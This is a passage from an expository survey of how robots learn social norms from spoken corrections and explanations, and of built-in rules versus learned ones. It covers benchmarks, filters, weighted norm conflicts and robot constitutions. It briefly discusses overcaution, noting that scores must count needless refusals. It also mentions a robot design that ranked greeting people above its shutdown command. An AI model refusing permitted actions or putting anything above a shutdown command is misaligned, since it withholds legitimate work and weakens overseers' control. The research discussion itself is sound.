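On MannersDB+, the best classifiers for the first step were right about 56% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, and human judges were right 45% of the time. A robot that relied on such a classifier would often ask for an explanation when it didn't need one and fail to ask when it did.

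The third step did better. The table gives the typical error in points on the five-point scale (root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight) and the correlation with people's ratings. The first row covers all the data, and the other two cover only ratings whose explanations fit the categories.

| Method | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 1.37 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o, corrected without explanations | 1.21 | 0.47 |
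| GPT-4o, corrected with explanations (GRACE) | 1.09 | 0.57 |

More than half of the improvement seems to come from training on people's ratings, and the rest from their explanations. But GRACE uses each person's explanation to predict the same ratings that the person was explaining. Someone who writes that the robot is dangerously close, for example, hints at a low score. Doğan and colleagues kept all annotations of an image in the same part of the data, so the network could not have memorised the test scenes, but the explanations still hint at the ratings.

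The test has some value because a robot that asks its user for a reason would have the same kind of information. But a user who has to explain what would be appropriate could give the verdict at the same time. A more useful test would use a person's explanation of one scene to predict that person's ratings of another, to see whether the explanation helps with the next decision.

Ozbey and colleagues achieved a similar error on MannersDB+ without using explanations. They adapted a technique that online shops use to recommend products, using each person's other ratings to learn what that person tends to find appropriate. This reduced the error from 1.26–1.31 to 1.09–1.13, depending on the underlying model. The comparison with GRACE is rough because the two studies divided the data differently, but it suggests that explanations may help partly by revealing something about the rater, such as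 how strict they are. A program given only the scene must make the same prediction for every rater, even when they disagree. The system in *Mind the Context* (2026) avoids this problem by averaging the ratings of each image, but a robot trained this way does not learn which people its behavior might annoy.

GRACE can also run in reverse and produce likely reasons for a set of scores. For one scene with low scores for vacuuming and mopping, it produced the explanation that the robot was close to people and the room was crowded. This was correct, but the network had inferred it from the scores without access to the scene. A robot that gave a user such a reason would be presenting a plausible guess as an observation. Doğan and colleagues had not yet tried the system on a robot.

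### Corrections that change what a robot pays attention to

Several systems from 2026 let people correct a robot in words while it works. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which takes up the coffee-carrying task that Merker and colleagues used. It changes the list of features in the robot's reward function and leaves demonstrations to determine their weights. When a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can make up to three edits:

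- It *adds* a missing feature, here the distance to the laptop.
- It *generalises* a feature that is too specific, so that the robot also avoids phones and other electronics.
- It *masks* a feature that doesn't matter, such as the distance to a wooden bowl.

In simulated navigation tasks, the researchers scored the learned behaviour from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). When a correction required all three edits, FLEX scored 0.99, compared with 0.69 for an earlier method that could only add features. The difference grew over a series of corrections because the earlier method accumulated irrelevant features.

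Twelve people then tried FLEX and two alternatives by watching a simulated robot arm and typing corrections. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both alternatives for understanding what they meant. However, the researchers had chosen the preference for participants to teach, and the screen showed the path the robot should have taken. At home, people would have to notice the problem and decide what they wanted. FLEX also learns only which features matter, so it ignores "even further" in "stay even further away from the laptop".

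Generalising a correction is the step closest to learning a norm, and it depends on the reason for the correction. Someone who says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" is probably worried about electronics in general. Someone who says "Don't touch that laptop, it's Casey's" wants the robot to avoid Casey's umbrella too, but not the spare laptop nearby. FLEX relies on the language model's common sense to choose which objects a correction covers. According to the paper, this works for widely held preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones.

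### Making a correction last

Some robots store corrections so that people don't have to repeat them. *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (2026) describes a robot that people can interrupt at any time to tell it what it is doing wrong. A language model removes details that apply only to the current task, tries to extract a more general lesson, and stores it in a "skillbook" under the action and objects involved. The robot can retrieve the lesson in similar situations. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) uses a similar library, in which each correction becomes a short rule or a piece of code. A language model receives the whole library when it writes a new program for the robot.

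These libraries mainly store advice on how to do a task, such as how to grip an object, but they could store "leave Casey's mug alone" just as well. Filing that lesson under "pick up" and "mug" would help the robot find it when it next reaches for a mug, but not when it is about to wipe Casey's desk.

A correction can also arrive when the robot is already halfway through the wrong task. *RoboThink* (2026) found that the right instruction isn't enough at that point. The robot does better if it first retraces its movements to a position from which it knows how to begin the new task. In a simulated test where the robot's instruction had mixed up two objects, rewriting the instruction and undoing the movements raised success from 52% to 88%. If the robot is holding Casey's mug, politeness also requires it to undo its movements.

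The same work exposed a more basic problem with robots that convert language directly into movement. One such policy changed its movements in the same way whether the researchers told it that its arm was drifting in one direction or in the opposite one. It was reacting to the presence of feedback, not its content. The researchers' own system moved in the opposite direction when the feedback was reversed.

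*LUDIUS* (2026) applies this kind of reversal to social norms. Its simulated household gives the robot a set of rules, but a model that follows them may only be doing what is customary in most homes. The researchers therefore reversed the rules in 11 episodes and retested models that had passed with the original ones. For example, a robot that knocks before entering a bedroom shows that it is following the household's instructions only if it also stops knocking when told to. For a similar reason, *NormGym* (2026) tests models on 50 arbitrary norms, which they can't have learned from ordinary manners. Models can also fail to follow familiar norms, even when told the rule. When Zhao and colleagues stated the rule to the planners in NormAct, compliance rose from 38% to 97% for giving way to people, but only from 7% to 49% for giving priority to an elderly person.

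A robot that follows every correction can learn the wrong thing, since people can be mistaken or dishonest. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) notes that correction systems typically take what the user says as valid guidance. Its alternative, designed for agents in text-based environments, treats a correction as a hypothesis. The agent compares it with what it has observed and, if that doesn't settle the matter, takes an action to check. This works well for "the cup is in the cupboard", because the agent can open the cupboard. It would have been less help when Jake claimed Xuan's object, because the robot couldn't have found out whose it was by looking and would have had to ask Xuan.

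## Why learning from explanation is still difficult

A new colleague who hears "Don't, that's Casey's!" will probably leave Casey's mug alone from then on, and Blake's mug too. A robot gets the same result only if it manages five things:

1. It links the words to things it can sense and do.
2. It gives the rule the right scope, such as everyone's belongings and not only Casey's.
3. It works out whether it lacked a rule or a fact.
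4. It reconciles the new norm with older ones and with what other people have told it.
5. It behaves differently later, after the conversation has ended.

A failure at any one step can prevent the robot from learning from an explanation. If each step succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five would succeed together only 59% of the time. A robot could therefore do well in tests of each step and still need the same correction repeatedly.

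### Linking the words to the world

*Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab et al., 2026) shows that the meaning of a request can depend on a norm. In its example, someone in a shared kitchen asks a robot for "a mug" when three are within reach, one clean and two with leftover coffee. People drink from clean mugs, so the robot should normally pass the clean one, but if the speaker is washing up, "a mug" means a dirty one. A correction such as "Not that one, it's dirty" helps only if the robot can tell which mug the speaker means and see the coffee at the bottom of it.

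Abrams and colleagues generated 9,000 written scenes of this kind and asked twelve language models which object the speaker meant. On average, the models chose the expected object 44% of the time, and 71% when given the relevant norms. GPT-4.1 improved from 60% to almost 100%. But the scenes included which mug was dirty, so the models didn't have to perceive anything. When the planners tested by Zhao and colleagues had to work from images, they followed a stated rule in only 64% of trials. The two tasks differ in other ways, so perception may not explain the whole gap.

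Newer models do better in *LUDIUS*, where a model controls a household robot through simulated weeks of family life. The six strongest models each passed between 76% and 84% of the 750 episodes, but they had a lot of help. The software names each speaker and labels the faces it recognises, and when the model issues a command to pick up "the blue cup", the simulator finds the nearest match. A real robot would have to identify speakers, faces and objects itself, even when there are three grey mugs on the worktop.

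### Whose things, and for how long

The robot that Tan and colleagues built to learn ownership rules never applies a rule more broadly than it was stated. This follows Grice's reasoning that a speaker who meant everyone's belongings would probably have said so. The same reasoning can mislead a robot when the speaker uses a specific word to give a reason. Someone who says "Don't, that's Casey's!" names Casey to explain that ownership made the act wrong, and assumes that the listener already knows the general rule.

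Suppose the robot considers two possibilities, that only Casey's things are off limits (narrow) or that everyone's are (wide). Under the narrow rule, a speaker would say "that's Casey's" with a probability of, say, 0.9. Under the wide rule the probability is 0.5, because the speaker might equally have said "that's not yours". If the robot starts with no preference between the rules, Bayes' rule gives

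P(wide | words) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.36

so it leans towards the narrow rule. If it already knows that nearly all offices protect everyone's belongings and starts at 0.95 for the wide rule, the result is 0.91. The background knowledge makes the difference, and a language model has plenty of it. The same knowledge would mislead the robot in an office that shares all its mugs except one that Casey inherited from a grandmother.

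Language models are now fairly good at judging what a speaker means. In one *LUDIUS* example, the robot asks whether to clear a cup and the resident replies that the table will have a bit more room now. The robot should clear that cup and nothing else. Six models, the best from each developer, passed about 88% of the episodes that depend on unstated meaning. But the designers gave each episode one appropriate outcome, and at home even the speaker may not have decided how far a rule extends. Abrams and colleagues also mention an older tidying system whose language model sometimes generalised too far, for example by treating all drawers as equivalent.

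How long a rule applies is harder to infer from a single sentence, but the robot could simply ask, "Just for today?"

### A missing rule or a missing fact

Suppose a robot takes a pair of scissors from the office kitchen to open a parcel, and someone calls out "No!" The robot believed that the scissors had no owner and that it could use anything without an owner, but it can't tell from "No!" which belief was wrong. It may have lacked a fact, such as that the scissors are Blake's, or a rule, such as that kitchen tools are only for food. Learning the rule would also stop it from opening parcels with the bread knife, whereas learning the fact would only change how it treats that pair of scissors.

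Tan and colleagues used a 10% rule of thumb for this choice. Suppose people have given the robot 50 verdicts on single objects. If five conflict with its rules, the robot concludes that the scissors probably have an owner, but if six conflict, it looks for a new rule. An old misunderstanding about a mug can therefore change how the robot interprets "No!" People can avoid this by giving a reason, such as "they're Blake's" or "those are for food."

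The speaker may also be wrong. Casey may have donated the mug to the kitchen yesterday, while the person who now says "that's Casey's!" was out. To handle this, the robot has to keep track of what each person knows. *LUDIUS* tests this with cases such as a resident who asks for an apple that a housemate has since thrown away. The same six models averaged 66% on such episodes, compared with 87% on those that mainly required remembering people's preferences and routines. Individual models' scores on the episodes about people's beliefs ranged from 27% to 87%.

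Models can also be slow to revise a wrong rule. In *NormGym*, where a newcomer has to infer a community's hidden norm, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that nobody may go within six squares of a member of another group. It then observed others make 173 such moves, none of which the community punished, but it revised the rule only after receiving a penalty itself. A robot that inferred the wrong rule from an explanation might also keep it despite contrary evidence.

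### When teachers disagree

On Monday, Casey tells the robot to leave the mug on the desk. On Tuesday, the office manager tells it to clear every desk by six. The newer instruction might replace the older one, or the more specific one might still apply as an exception. If the robot knows the reasons, it may not have to choose. Casey hasn't finished the coffee, and the manager wants the desks clear so the cleaners can wipe them. The robot can lift the mug, wait for the cleaner, and put it back.

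Some systems have less of this problem because of what people teach them. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) presents SocialBot, an agent on Microsoft Teams that learns privacy norms several users state in ordinary sentences and follows them as they change. When one user, Karli, tells it, "You must share my likes about AI," nobody else has an obvious claim to decide whether it should, but people who share a kitchen have no such division of authority over its norms.

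In *LUDIUS*, the six strongest models passed 77% to 87% of the episodes about one family's stated customs, but only 62% to 77% of those where a request affects several people. Some episodes in the second group concern problems other than conflicting norms, such as two housemates hiding a present from a third, so the lower scores don't measure only how well models handle conflicting norms.

People don't always agree on how to resolve a conflict. Abrams and colleagues asked people about scenes in which a robot tidies a library and must give dirty items on the floor priority over books. Only 31% of the answers named the expected object alone, and 29% didn't include it. A test that accepts only one answer to such a conflict may penalise a model for a choice that many people would make.

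### After the conversation

A robot's language model may respond perfectly when Casey explains a rule on Monday, yet retain nothing of it on Friday, when the robot tidies the office without Casey. This is because ordinary conversation doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training. The robot's software must repeat the rule in every prompt, store it where the model can look it up, or train the model on it.

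In *LUDIUS*, every prompt contains the household's standing rules, and before each episode a separate model fills the robot's memory with facts from earlier days. Those facts come from a history in which the robot behaved correctly, whatever it really did. If the robot misunderstands an explanation on Monday, its memory on Tuesday is still based on correct behavior. In a real home, nobody would correct the robot's memory this way.

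Access to everything people have said isn't enough. When GPT-5.6 Sol could read the full text of all earlier scenes, it passed 67% of the episodes in the three main households. With a memory that returned ten facts per query, it passed 77%, although it did slightly worse in one household than it had with the full text. Five of the ten facts are those most similar to the query, and the other five get a bonus for being recent. The bonus shrinks about sevenfold each day, so by Friday a rule from Monday has to resemble the query to be returned.

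Training could make a norm more durable, but later training might erase it. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes an experiment in which a language model would first learn a rule from human feedback, then train in a sandbox that rewards only finishing the task. Another run would reverse the order. The experiment would also compare training on current observations with training that replays the full history. Researchers would then check whether the model still respects the rule in unfamiliar situations.

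### Perhaps the robot only needs the local rules

The problem may be easier than all of this suggests. A language model already encodes common knowledge, such as that people own mugs, patients need rest and queues have an end. A household or hospital might only have to tell the robot how it differs from others, perhaps in a page of house rules.

Two recent experiments support this view. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to infer one of the arbitrary norms in *NormGym*, such as a ban on one of several exits, it completed its task without a violation in 44.0% of trials. Telling it the norm raised the rate to 90.7%, and the rate was still 88.7% in buildings with an unfamiliar layout.

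The other evidence comes from the reversed rules in *LUDIUS*. In 56 of the 57 cases where a model had passed with the original rule, it also passed with the reversed one. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, handed an object to an elder with both hands under one rule and with one hand under the other. In the remaining case, Gemini kept searching its memory until it ran out of attempts. The comparison left out 20 of the 77 possible cases, half of them from the old GPT-4o, because the model hadn't passed with the original rule. Even so, models that can follow a household's rule seem able to follow its opposite.

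The view is therefore largely right about rules that somebody has already worked out and written down. In both experiments, the researchers had chosen the rule's scope, separated the rule from the facts and put it in the prompt. *NormGym* also gives the model a written map with everyone's position, group and latest action. A robot told "Don't, that's Casey's!" gets neither a worked-out rule nor a map.

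Someone also has to write the page of house rules. People rarely notice their own customs until a visitor breaks one, and the writer would have to guess which customs the model doesn't expect. The robot would have to learn any customs missing from the page from people's reactions. In *NormGym*, the best model at this, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55.3% of trials.

### What a norm is for

Even a complete, correctly stored rule can fail. Suppose the robot has learned never to touch Casey's mug and then sees the mug sliding off a tilted tray. Casey would be grateful if the robot caught it, even though that would break the rule.

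*Understanding the spirit of a norm* (Arnold and Scheutz, *AI Magazine*, 2023) argues that the wording of a norm can fail to capture its purpose. For example, a shopper who brings twelve giant cases of bottles to the "12 items or less" queue obeys the sign but annoys everyone behind. In a real incident in Pittsburgh, a delivery robot paused at a crossing in the middle of the dropped kerb and blocked a person in a wheelchair.

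Adding more conditions to the rule doesn't solve this, because the rule's purpose also determines its limits. Paramedics may talk in a library, and people in the bookstore next door should make way for them too. An electrician making a critical repair to the building's wiring should keep working. Arnold and Scheutz doubt that anyone could list such cases in advance.

Arnold and Scheutz also doubt that a robot could learn the purpose of a rule from feedback alone. When someone follows the letter of a rule but misses its purpose, people may only roll their eyes, and a signal of approval or disapproval doesn't include the reason for it. Arnold and Scheutz ask how many comparisons between actions a model would need to learn "wait for your turn", and whether even 1,000 would be enough. But if a store manager tells a cleaning robot, "Clean another aisle, this one is not safe," the robot can adjust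 immediately, without having practised on that kind of spill. They conclude that robots need to combine explicit reasoning with learning from data.

Their main target was reward learning, and language models have weakened the argument since then. In one *LUDIUS* episode, a young child mistakes a cup of wine for juice and asks for it. A robot that only refuses fails, because the cup is still within her reach. The six strongest models passed between 70% and 86% of the episodes about safety, so they often act on an unstated purpose. But the reason children shouldn't drink wine is common knowledge, and a model has much less information about why an office forbids drinks over one particular desk.

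Reasoning from purposes also makes a robot easier to persuade. Someone who wants the mug can say that Casey won't mind, or that the meeting is more important. Arnold and Scheutz recognise this danger and suggest limiting how far a robot may reason about norms. A robot that follows only the wording of a norm is harder to persuade, but it lets the mug fall.

### Doubt at every level

In *Learning Normativity: A Research Agenda*, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argues that a learner can't fully trust any feedback about norms, including feedback on how to interpret feedback. His main example, according to a review by Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, is language. People learn English without a perfect standard to copy, since nobody can state all its rules, native speakers make mistakes, and corrections are rare and sometimes wrong.

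Suppose Blake says "fine" when a robot clears a desk, and the robot takes this as approval. Later Blake explains, "When I say 'fine' like that, I'm annoyed." The robot should reinterpret every earlier "fine", but Blake may have been joking or describing only that one morning. The robot needs some way to judge what people say about their own remarks, and people could have reason to correct that method too.

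Most systems stop this regress by fixing the method of interpretation in advance. For example, no teacher can tell Tan and colleagues' robot that people in this office usually mean more than they say. Demski wants a system that learns at all levels together and lets people give feedback on how it reached its answer. A robot that leaves Casey's mug alone because the mug is red has behaved correctly, so only feedback on its reasoning would reveal the mistake.

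Jérémy objects that language has no single correct usage, since journalists and novelists follow different norms. Jérémy also finds none of the suggested ways out of the regress satisfactory. If one learner handles every level, it's unclear what would correct that learner. If it accepts feedback about itself, the result depends heavily on its starting assumptions. Jérémy doesn't count this as a failure, because the essay sets out open problems without claiming to solve them.

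An office robot may not need unlimited levels, since people manage with two or three. It would help if the robot stored Blake's exact words along with its own interpretation, because it couldn't reinterpret them later if it had kept only "approved".

### Testing what a reason adds

Several studies come close to measuring how much a reason improves learning beyond the examples that come with it. In GRACE, people's explanations helped predict the same ratings they explained, so the test didn't involve a later decision. *NormGym* tests models in new places, but it gives them the whole rule without a reason and keeps that rule in the prompt.

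*NORMCRAFT* (2026) describes training data about cultural norms from 124 countries and regions. Of its 1,290 examples, 521 give reasons. The developers added reasons to 251 existing examples of violations and then included 270 new ones. Comparing a model trained on the full set with one trained on the original examples would not isolate the effect of the reasons, because the full set also has more examples. It would be cleaner to compare a model trained on the 251 examples with reasons to one trained on the same 251 without them.

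A robot version of the experiment could use an invented workshop norm that is absent from every model's training data. The norm is that nobody may move a tool the night shift has laid out, because its position shows which job comes next. The robot reaches for six tools, and a worker stops it three times. The three forbidden tools are all red, lie on the left-hand bench and were laid out by the night shift. The three permitted tools have none of these properties.

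Every robot gets the same six examples and hears who laid out each tool. This matters because "that's Casey's" supplies a fact as well as a reason, and the fact alone might account for any improvement. The robots then differ only in what the worker adds:

- One group hears the reason.
- Another hears the general rule without the reason.
- A third hears a remark of similar length that contains neither, such as "please leave that exactly where you found it".

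A week later, the researchers clear the conversation, leaving each robot only what it has stored, and test the robots with new tools, a different night crew and another workshop. One test item is a blue clamp that the night shift has left on the right-hand bench. The robot should leave it alone, but a robot that had picked one of the three possible rules at random would do so only a third of the time. Another item is a red tool that nobody laid out, which the robot should move without hesitation. The score has to count needless refusals as well as violations, because otherwise a robot that never touches anything would get the best score.

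The last item is a dirty bench with the night shift's tools on it. A robot that has learned only the rule has to leave the bench dirty or ask for help, but one that understands the reason could note where each tool lies, lift it, wipe underneath and put it back exactly where it was.

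## Which rules to build in and which to learn

A *built-in rule* is a constraint that designers or regulators set before deployment and that the robot's learning cannot change. Few people would object to such rules for physical safety, since a workshop can't let a robot learn by trial and error how hard it may press on somebody's hand. It is harder to decide how far to use them for social norms, such as those about property, privacy and taking turns. A robot can learn some of these norms by trial and error, for example to leave the night shift's tools where they are.

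### The case for built-in rules

A built-in rule works from the robot's first minute, which matters most when even one mistake would be unacceptable. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that trial and error is the wrong way to learn not to stab people, and that norms exist so that nobody has to try everything.

A robot can learn beforehand, in simulation or from recordings, or under a supervisor who catches its mistakes, as SPARC's teacher did. This removes much of the danger, but only in situations that resemble the practice ones. A robot that learns by watching also can't choose what it sees, so it may never have seen anyone carry a knife past a child. Built-in rules can fail too, because the robot has to recognise when they apply. A robot with the rule "Never point a blade at a person" could still point one at a crouching child if it mistakes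 the child for a cushion.

People can also read a built-in rule before the robot arrives. A hospital's safety officer can check twenty written prohibitions in an afternoon but can't check the billions of weights in a neural network. Learned rules can have the same advantage if the robot writes them down. For example, anyone can read the ownership rules that Tan and colleagues' robot inferred from people's objections.

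The remaining argument is that robots that learn from people can learn from bad teachers. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from people on Twitter in 2016 and soon sounded like a Nazi supporter. Arnold and colleagues use an imaginary shop to show how bad examples spread. A trinket there costs $30 and is worth $60 to a shopper, so buying it earns the shopper 60 − 30 = 30 points. Walking out without paying earns 60 points, minus 100 if the shopper gets caught, for an average of 60 − 100p, where p is the probability of getting caught. If p is below 30%, stealing earns more on average than buying, so a shopper that learns from these rewards will steal, and a robot that infers its own rewards by watching this shopper will steal too.

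But designers can be bad teachers as well. A customer who teaches one robot to shoplift causes trouble in one shop, while a bad rule built in by the manufacturer does so wherever the robot is sold, and the people there can't teach it to behave otherwise.

### The case for learning

There are too many norms for anyone to list. NormBank alone contains more than 150,000. Building in a few general rules would reduce the number a robot needs for property, since one rule covers mugs, umbrellas and wallets. Other norms are less likely to follow from general rules, since nearly all the norms that people listed for Malle and colleagues were specific to one scene.

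Norms also differ between workplaces. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) notes that a factory might want its robots to freeze when people are around, while a hospital may need them to work close to people. The hospital could write its own rules when it installs the robot, so the robot wouldn't have to learn this difference. But those rules can cover only what the hospital's managers know about, and they probably don't know that a particular nurse can't bear anyone moving her chair.

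Norms also change, and a manufacturer can update a built-in rule only after someone notices the change and reports it. If a ward starts keeping the lights low after lunch, the people there will know months before the manufacturer does, if it ever finds out. Kasenberg (2017), in *AI Ethics*, concludes that programming norms by hand isn't enough, and that robots must also learn them from instruction and watching others.

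The roboticists Matthias Rolf, Nigel Crook and Jochen Steil propose that robots acquire ethics through socialisation, in their dealings with people. Designers then wouldn't have to settle every disputed moral question in advance, but the robot's ethics would depend on the people around it. A child who grows up among thieves will probably meet a teacher or neighbour who disapproves of theft, whereas a household robot may never meet anyone outside the household.

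Arnold and colleagues raise a different objection to inverse reinforcement learning, which applies to any robot that learns good behaviour without recording the norms behind it. When something goes wrong, people want to know what the robot was trying to do, why, which norm it was following and what it would have done in other circumstances. A robot that has only copied how people stand in line can't answer these questions. A robot that compares only people's movements may also see a contradiction when one person calls a nurse for somebody in pain and another holds the sufferer's hand, although both are following the same norm.

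This accountability argument is about how a robot stores its norms, although it is often read as a case for built-in rules. Arnold and colleagues consider it intractable to hard-code morality, and they want robots to learn norms from instruction and observation and store them as logical statements. A socialised robot that did this could account for its conduct, but bad teachers could still mislead it, and it could still make a first serious mistake. Those two dangers are better reasons than accountability for building a rule in.

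### What social mistakes cost

A robot that learns local norms from people's reactions will sometimes break them, and how much of this people should tolerate depends partly on the damage the violations do. *The Role of Social Norms in Human–Robot Interaction* (2025), by Lawrence, Jouaiti and colleagues, reviews the research on such violations. An earlier version of the review, in Lawrence's thesis *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement* (2023), covers articles up to February 2023 and concludes that people generally find robots that follow social norms more acceptable, trustworthy and effective. But most of the violations in the literature concern navigation or communication, and Lawrence calls for less reliance on online studies, simulations and questionnaires.

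Lawrence therefore had people compete in person against a Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm, in a scavenger hunt. With one group, the robot did four things wrong:

- It took the participant's object instead of its own.
- It deliberately damaged boxes labelled "fragile" to get at an object.
- It made a disruptive noise in a shared laboratory.
- It used part of the participant's turn to finish its own.

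The robot broke no norms with the control group. People who experienced the violations trusted the robot less, enjoyed the game less and felt more discomfort. Hand sensors measuring their pulse and skin conductance also registered changes. The journal version of the study, *Examining the Impact of Robot Norm Violations on Participants' Trust*, by Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues, reports 62 participants.

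Because one group experienced all four violations and the other none, the comparison can't show which violations caused the negative effects. The theft and the lost time may also have hurt participants' chances of winning, so some of the lost enjoyment may have come from doing badly in the game. The violations also differ in ways that matter for choosing between built-in and learned rules. A designer could forbid robots everywhere to crush boxes marked "fragile", but the noise was wrong because other people were working in that laboratory, and the researchers had to brief participants about it.

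Conversational mistakes also do harm. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people talked and made joint decisions with the robot Pepper. Pepper sometimes gave sound advice and sometimes interrupted or pushed illogical suggestions. It gestured, nodded and made eye contact with some participants, and stayed motionless with others. The researchers measured participants' trust, the robot's influence on their decisions, their brain activity (with a forehead sensor) and the hormone oxytocin.

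Errors reduced trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive. Oxytocin, popularly associated with affection, rose when an expressive robot made errors, and the people with the highest levels trusted it least and took its advice least often. Ayaz and colleagues interpret the hormone here as a sign of suspicion. The result is a correlation, so it doesn't show that oxytocin made anyone suspicious. Some of the lost influence was reasonable, since people should ignore illogical suggestions even when a robot makes them politely.

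These harms are real, but much less serious than a crushed hand. For a robot that learns on the job, it would be more useful to measure whether people forgive a mistake it doesn't repeat. If they do, most social norms can safely be left to learning. If one theft in a scavenger hunt ruins a working relationship for months, many more norms should be built in.

### Filtering actions before choosing

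Most practical designs combine fixed and learned parts. In the simplest, built-in rules remove some actions, and the robot picks the remaining action with the best learned score. A hospital robot with a linen trolley could use this method when it meets a patient with a drip stand in a narrow corridor.

| Action | Learned score | Built-in rule |
|---|---|---|
| Squeeze between the patient and the drip stand | 0.9 | Barred |
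| Wait until the corridor is clear | 0.7 | Allowed |
| Take the long way round | 0.4 | Allowed |

Squeezing through scores highest because it saves time and nobody has complained yet. The filter removes that option before the robot compares scores, so the robot waits, and no amount of feedback can make it squeeze through. The robot still learns from feedback whether to wait or go round. If nurses keep complaining about robots that block the corridor, the score for waiting may fall to 0.3, and the robot will go round.

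A penalty in the reward function doesn't give the same assurance. With a penalty of 0.3 for squeezing between the patient and the drip, the robot would wait at first, but it would go through once the learned score for doing so had risen from 0.9 to 1.1 in a busier ward.

Scheutz and Little describe several similar designs. A "shield" limits a learning robot to safe actions, and a "normative supervisor" continually checks its actions against a set of norms. A "restraining bolt" works more like the penalty, because it gives the robot negative rewards after a violation. People supply the norms for the supervisor and the bolt, but Scheutz and Little's own program learns its filter from demonstrators, so a filter can be a rule that was learned and then deliberately kept unchanged.

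Filtering has weaknesses that the table doesn't show. The robot has to recognise that the tube it sees connects the patient to the stand. It also needs a fallback when the rules forbid every option. The usual one is to stop, but a robot holding a heavy part above somebody's arm shouldn't simply let go or stay there. Scheutz and Little's guarantee against violations depends on their assumption that every attempted action succeeds, but a permitted action can go wrong. If 1% of permitted manoeuvres slipped into forbidden ones, a robot that made 100 a day would break a rule about once a day.

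### When the rules conflict

In Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround*, a robot is ordered to collect fuel from a pool, but the pool is dangerous to it and it must also protect itself, so it ends up circling the pool. A simple filter would do little better, because it has no way to resolve a conflict between two rules.

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, give each norm a weight and let the robot suspend norms at a price. They tested this on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with four norms:

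- Keep all rooms clean (weight 1).
- Don't talk to people while they are speaking (5).
- Don't get damaged (200).
- Don't injure people or allow them to be injured (40,000).

The robot can keep or suspend each norm at every time step. Suspending a norm of weight w at time t adds a penalty of γᵗw, where γ is 0.99, so a violation counts slightly less the later it happens. The robot looks for the policy with the lowest expected total penalty.

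In one scenario, a puddle would damage the robot but evaporates after three steps. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² ≈ 2.97, compared with 200 for damage, so the robot waits. If somebody makes a mess in the other room in the meantime, the robot cleans it up.

In another scenario, there is broken glass on the floor and a person is on the phone in the next room. The person may later walk in and get hurt, which the robot can prevent by warning them.

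| What the robot does about the glass | Violation cost |
|---|---|
| Ignores it for one step, with a 12.5% chance that the person walks in | 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001 |
| Vacuums it up and gets damaged | 200 |
| Warns the person, then leaves the glass for good | 3.96 + 100 = 103.96 |

Reaching the person takes one step, and there is an 80% chance that they will still be on the phone, so the expected cost of interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. The cost of suspending the cleaning norm forever is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The robot therefore interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

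Interrupting is sensible, but few householders would want a robot to announce broken glass and then leave it there permanently. The result also depends on the discount factor γ, which has little to do with manners. If γ were 0.995, neglecting the floor forever would carry a penalty of 200, the total would be about 204, and the robot would vacuum up the glass instead. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future violations should count for less.

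Weights also mean that no norm is absolute. Suppose the robot couldn't warn anyone, and the overall chance of an injury were below one in 400. Leaving the glass would then carry a penalty of 100 for the neglected floor plus less than 100 for the risk of injury, so the robot would protect itself and leave the person at risk. A designer who finds this unacceptable can rank norms strictly, so that preventing injury always comes first, an option that Kasenberg and Scheutz leave to future work. Using a filter for the most serious rules and weights for the rest would have a similar effect.

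The computation this method needs grows quickly as norms are added. Four norms give 16 combinations of "keep" and "suspend" at each step, and 20 norms give more than a million. The designers must also supply the norms, their weights and a complete model of how the world responds to the robot. In later work, Scheutz and his colleagues inferred weights, and even norms, from examples of good behaviour, but Scheutz and Little say this was feasible only in small domains.

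### Fixed rules with adjustable terms

A single rule can have a fixed part and a learned part. *SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) presents a control system for social robots that combines explicit norms with *fuzzy logic*, in which something can belong to a category to a degree between 0 and 1. Some rules link what the robot measures to a social meaning, such as "if the distance is low, the situation is probably a positive one". Others require or forbid actions in a given situation. Before it acts, the robot checks whether the action suits the social context.

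The range of distances that counts as "low" is adjustable. Suppose a designer treats any distance up to 1.5 metres as fully low and lets the degree fall evenly to 0 at 4 metres. Two metres is then low to a degree of (4 − 2) / (4 − 1.5) = 0.8. Where people stand closer together when they talk, the robot could learn to move these limits to 0.5 and 2.5 metres. Two metres would be low only to a degree of (2.5 − 2) / (2.5 − 0.5) = 0.25. The written rule stays the same and people can still read it, but its effect fits the local custom.

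Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad tried SONAR on a Nao robot in casual conversations, with a large language model producing the robot's replies. Participants found the conversations more positive and enjoyable than those with a robot that had no explicit social awareness, and they trusted the SONAR robot more. But the comparison robot also never took the initiative, so people may simply have preferred a livelier partner. The learning part worked from fairly little data, but only in simulated societies.

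Adjusting the limits of a term can't add a missing rule or correct a bad order of priorities. The version on the Nao ranked greeting people above commands to the robot, including the command to shut down. That hardly matters with a small talking robot, but a safety officer should catch this kind of fixed choice on a machine that carries patients.

### Written constitutions

Designers can write rules in ordinary sentences for a robot that runs on a language model. Sermanet and colleagues call such a set of rules a *constitution* and place it before each request to the model. They used models to write most of the rules. Given a photograph of a real home or office, a model proposed a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator added it. The model then suggested good and bad actions for the new scene, along with rules against the bad ones, such as never pointing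 a running chainsaw at a living being. Another program merged the rules and dropped those that overlapped or raised ethical conflicts.

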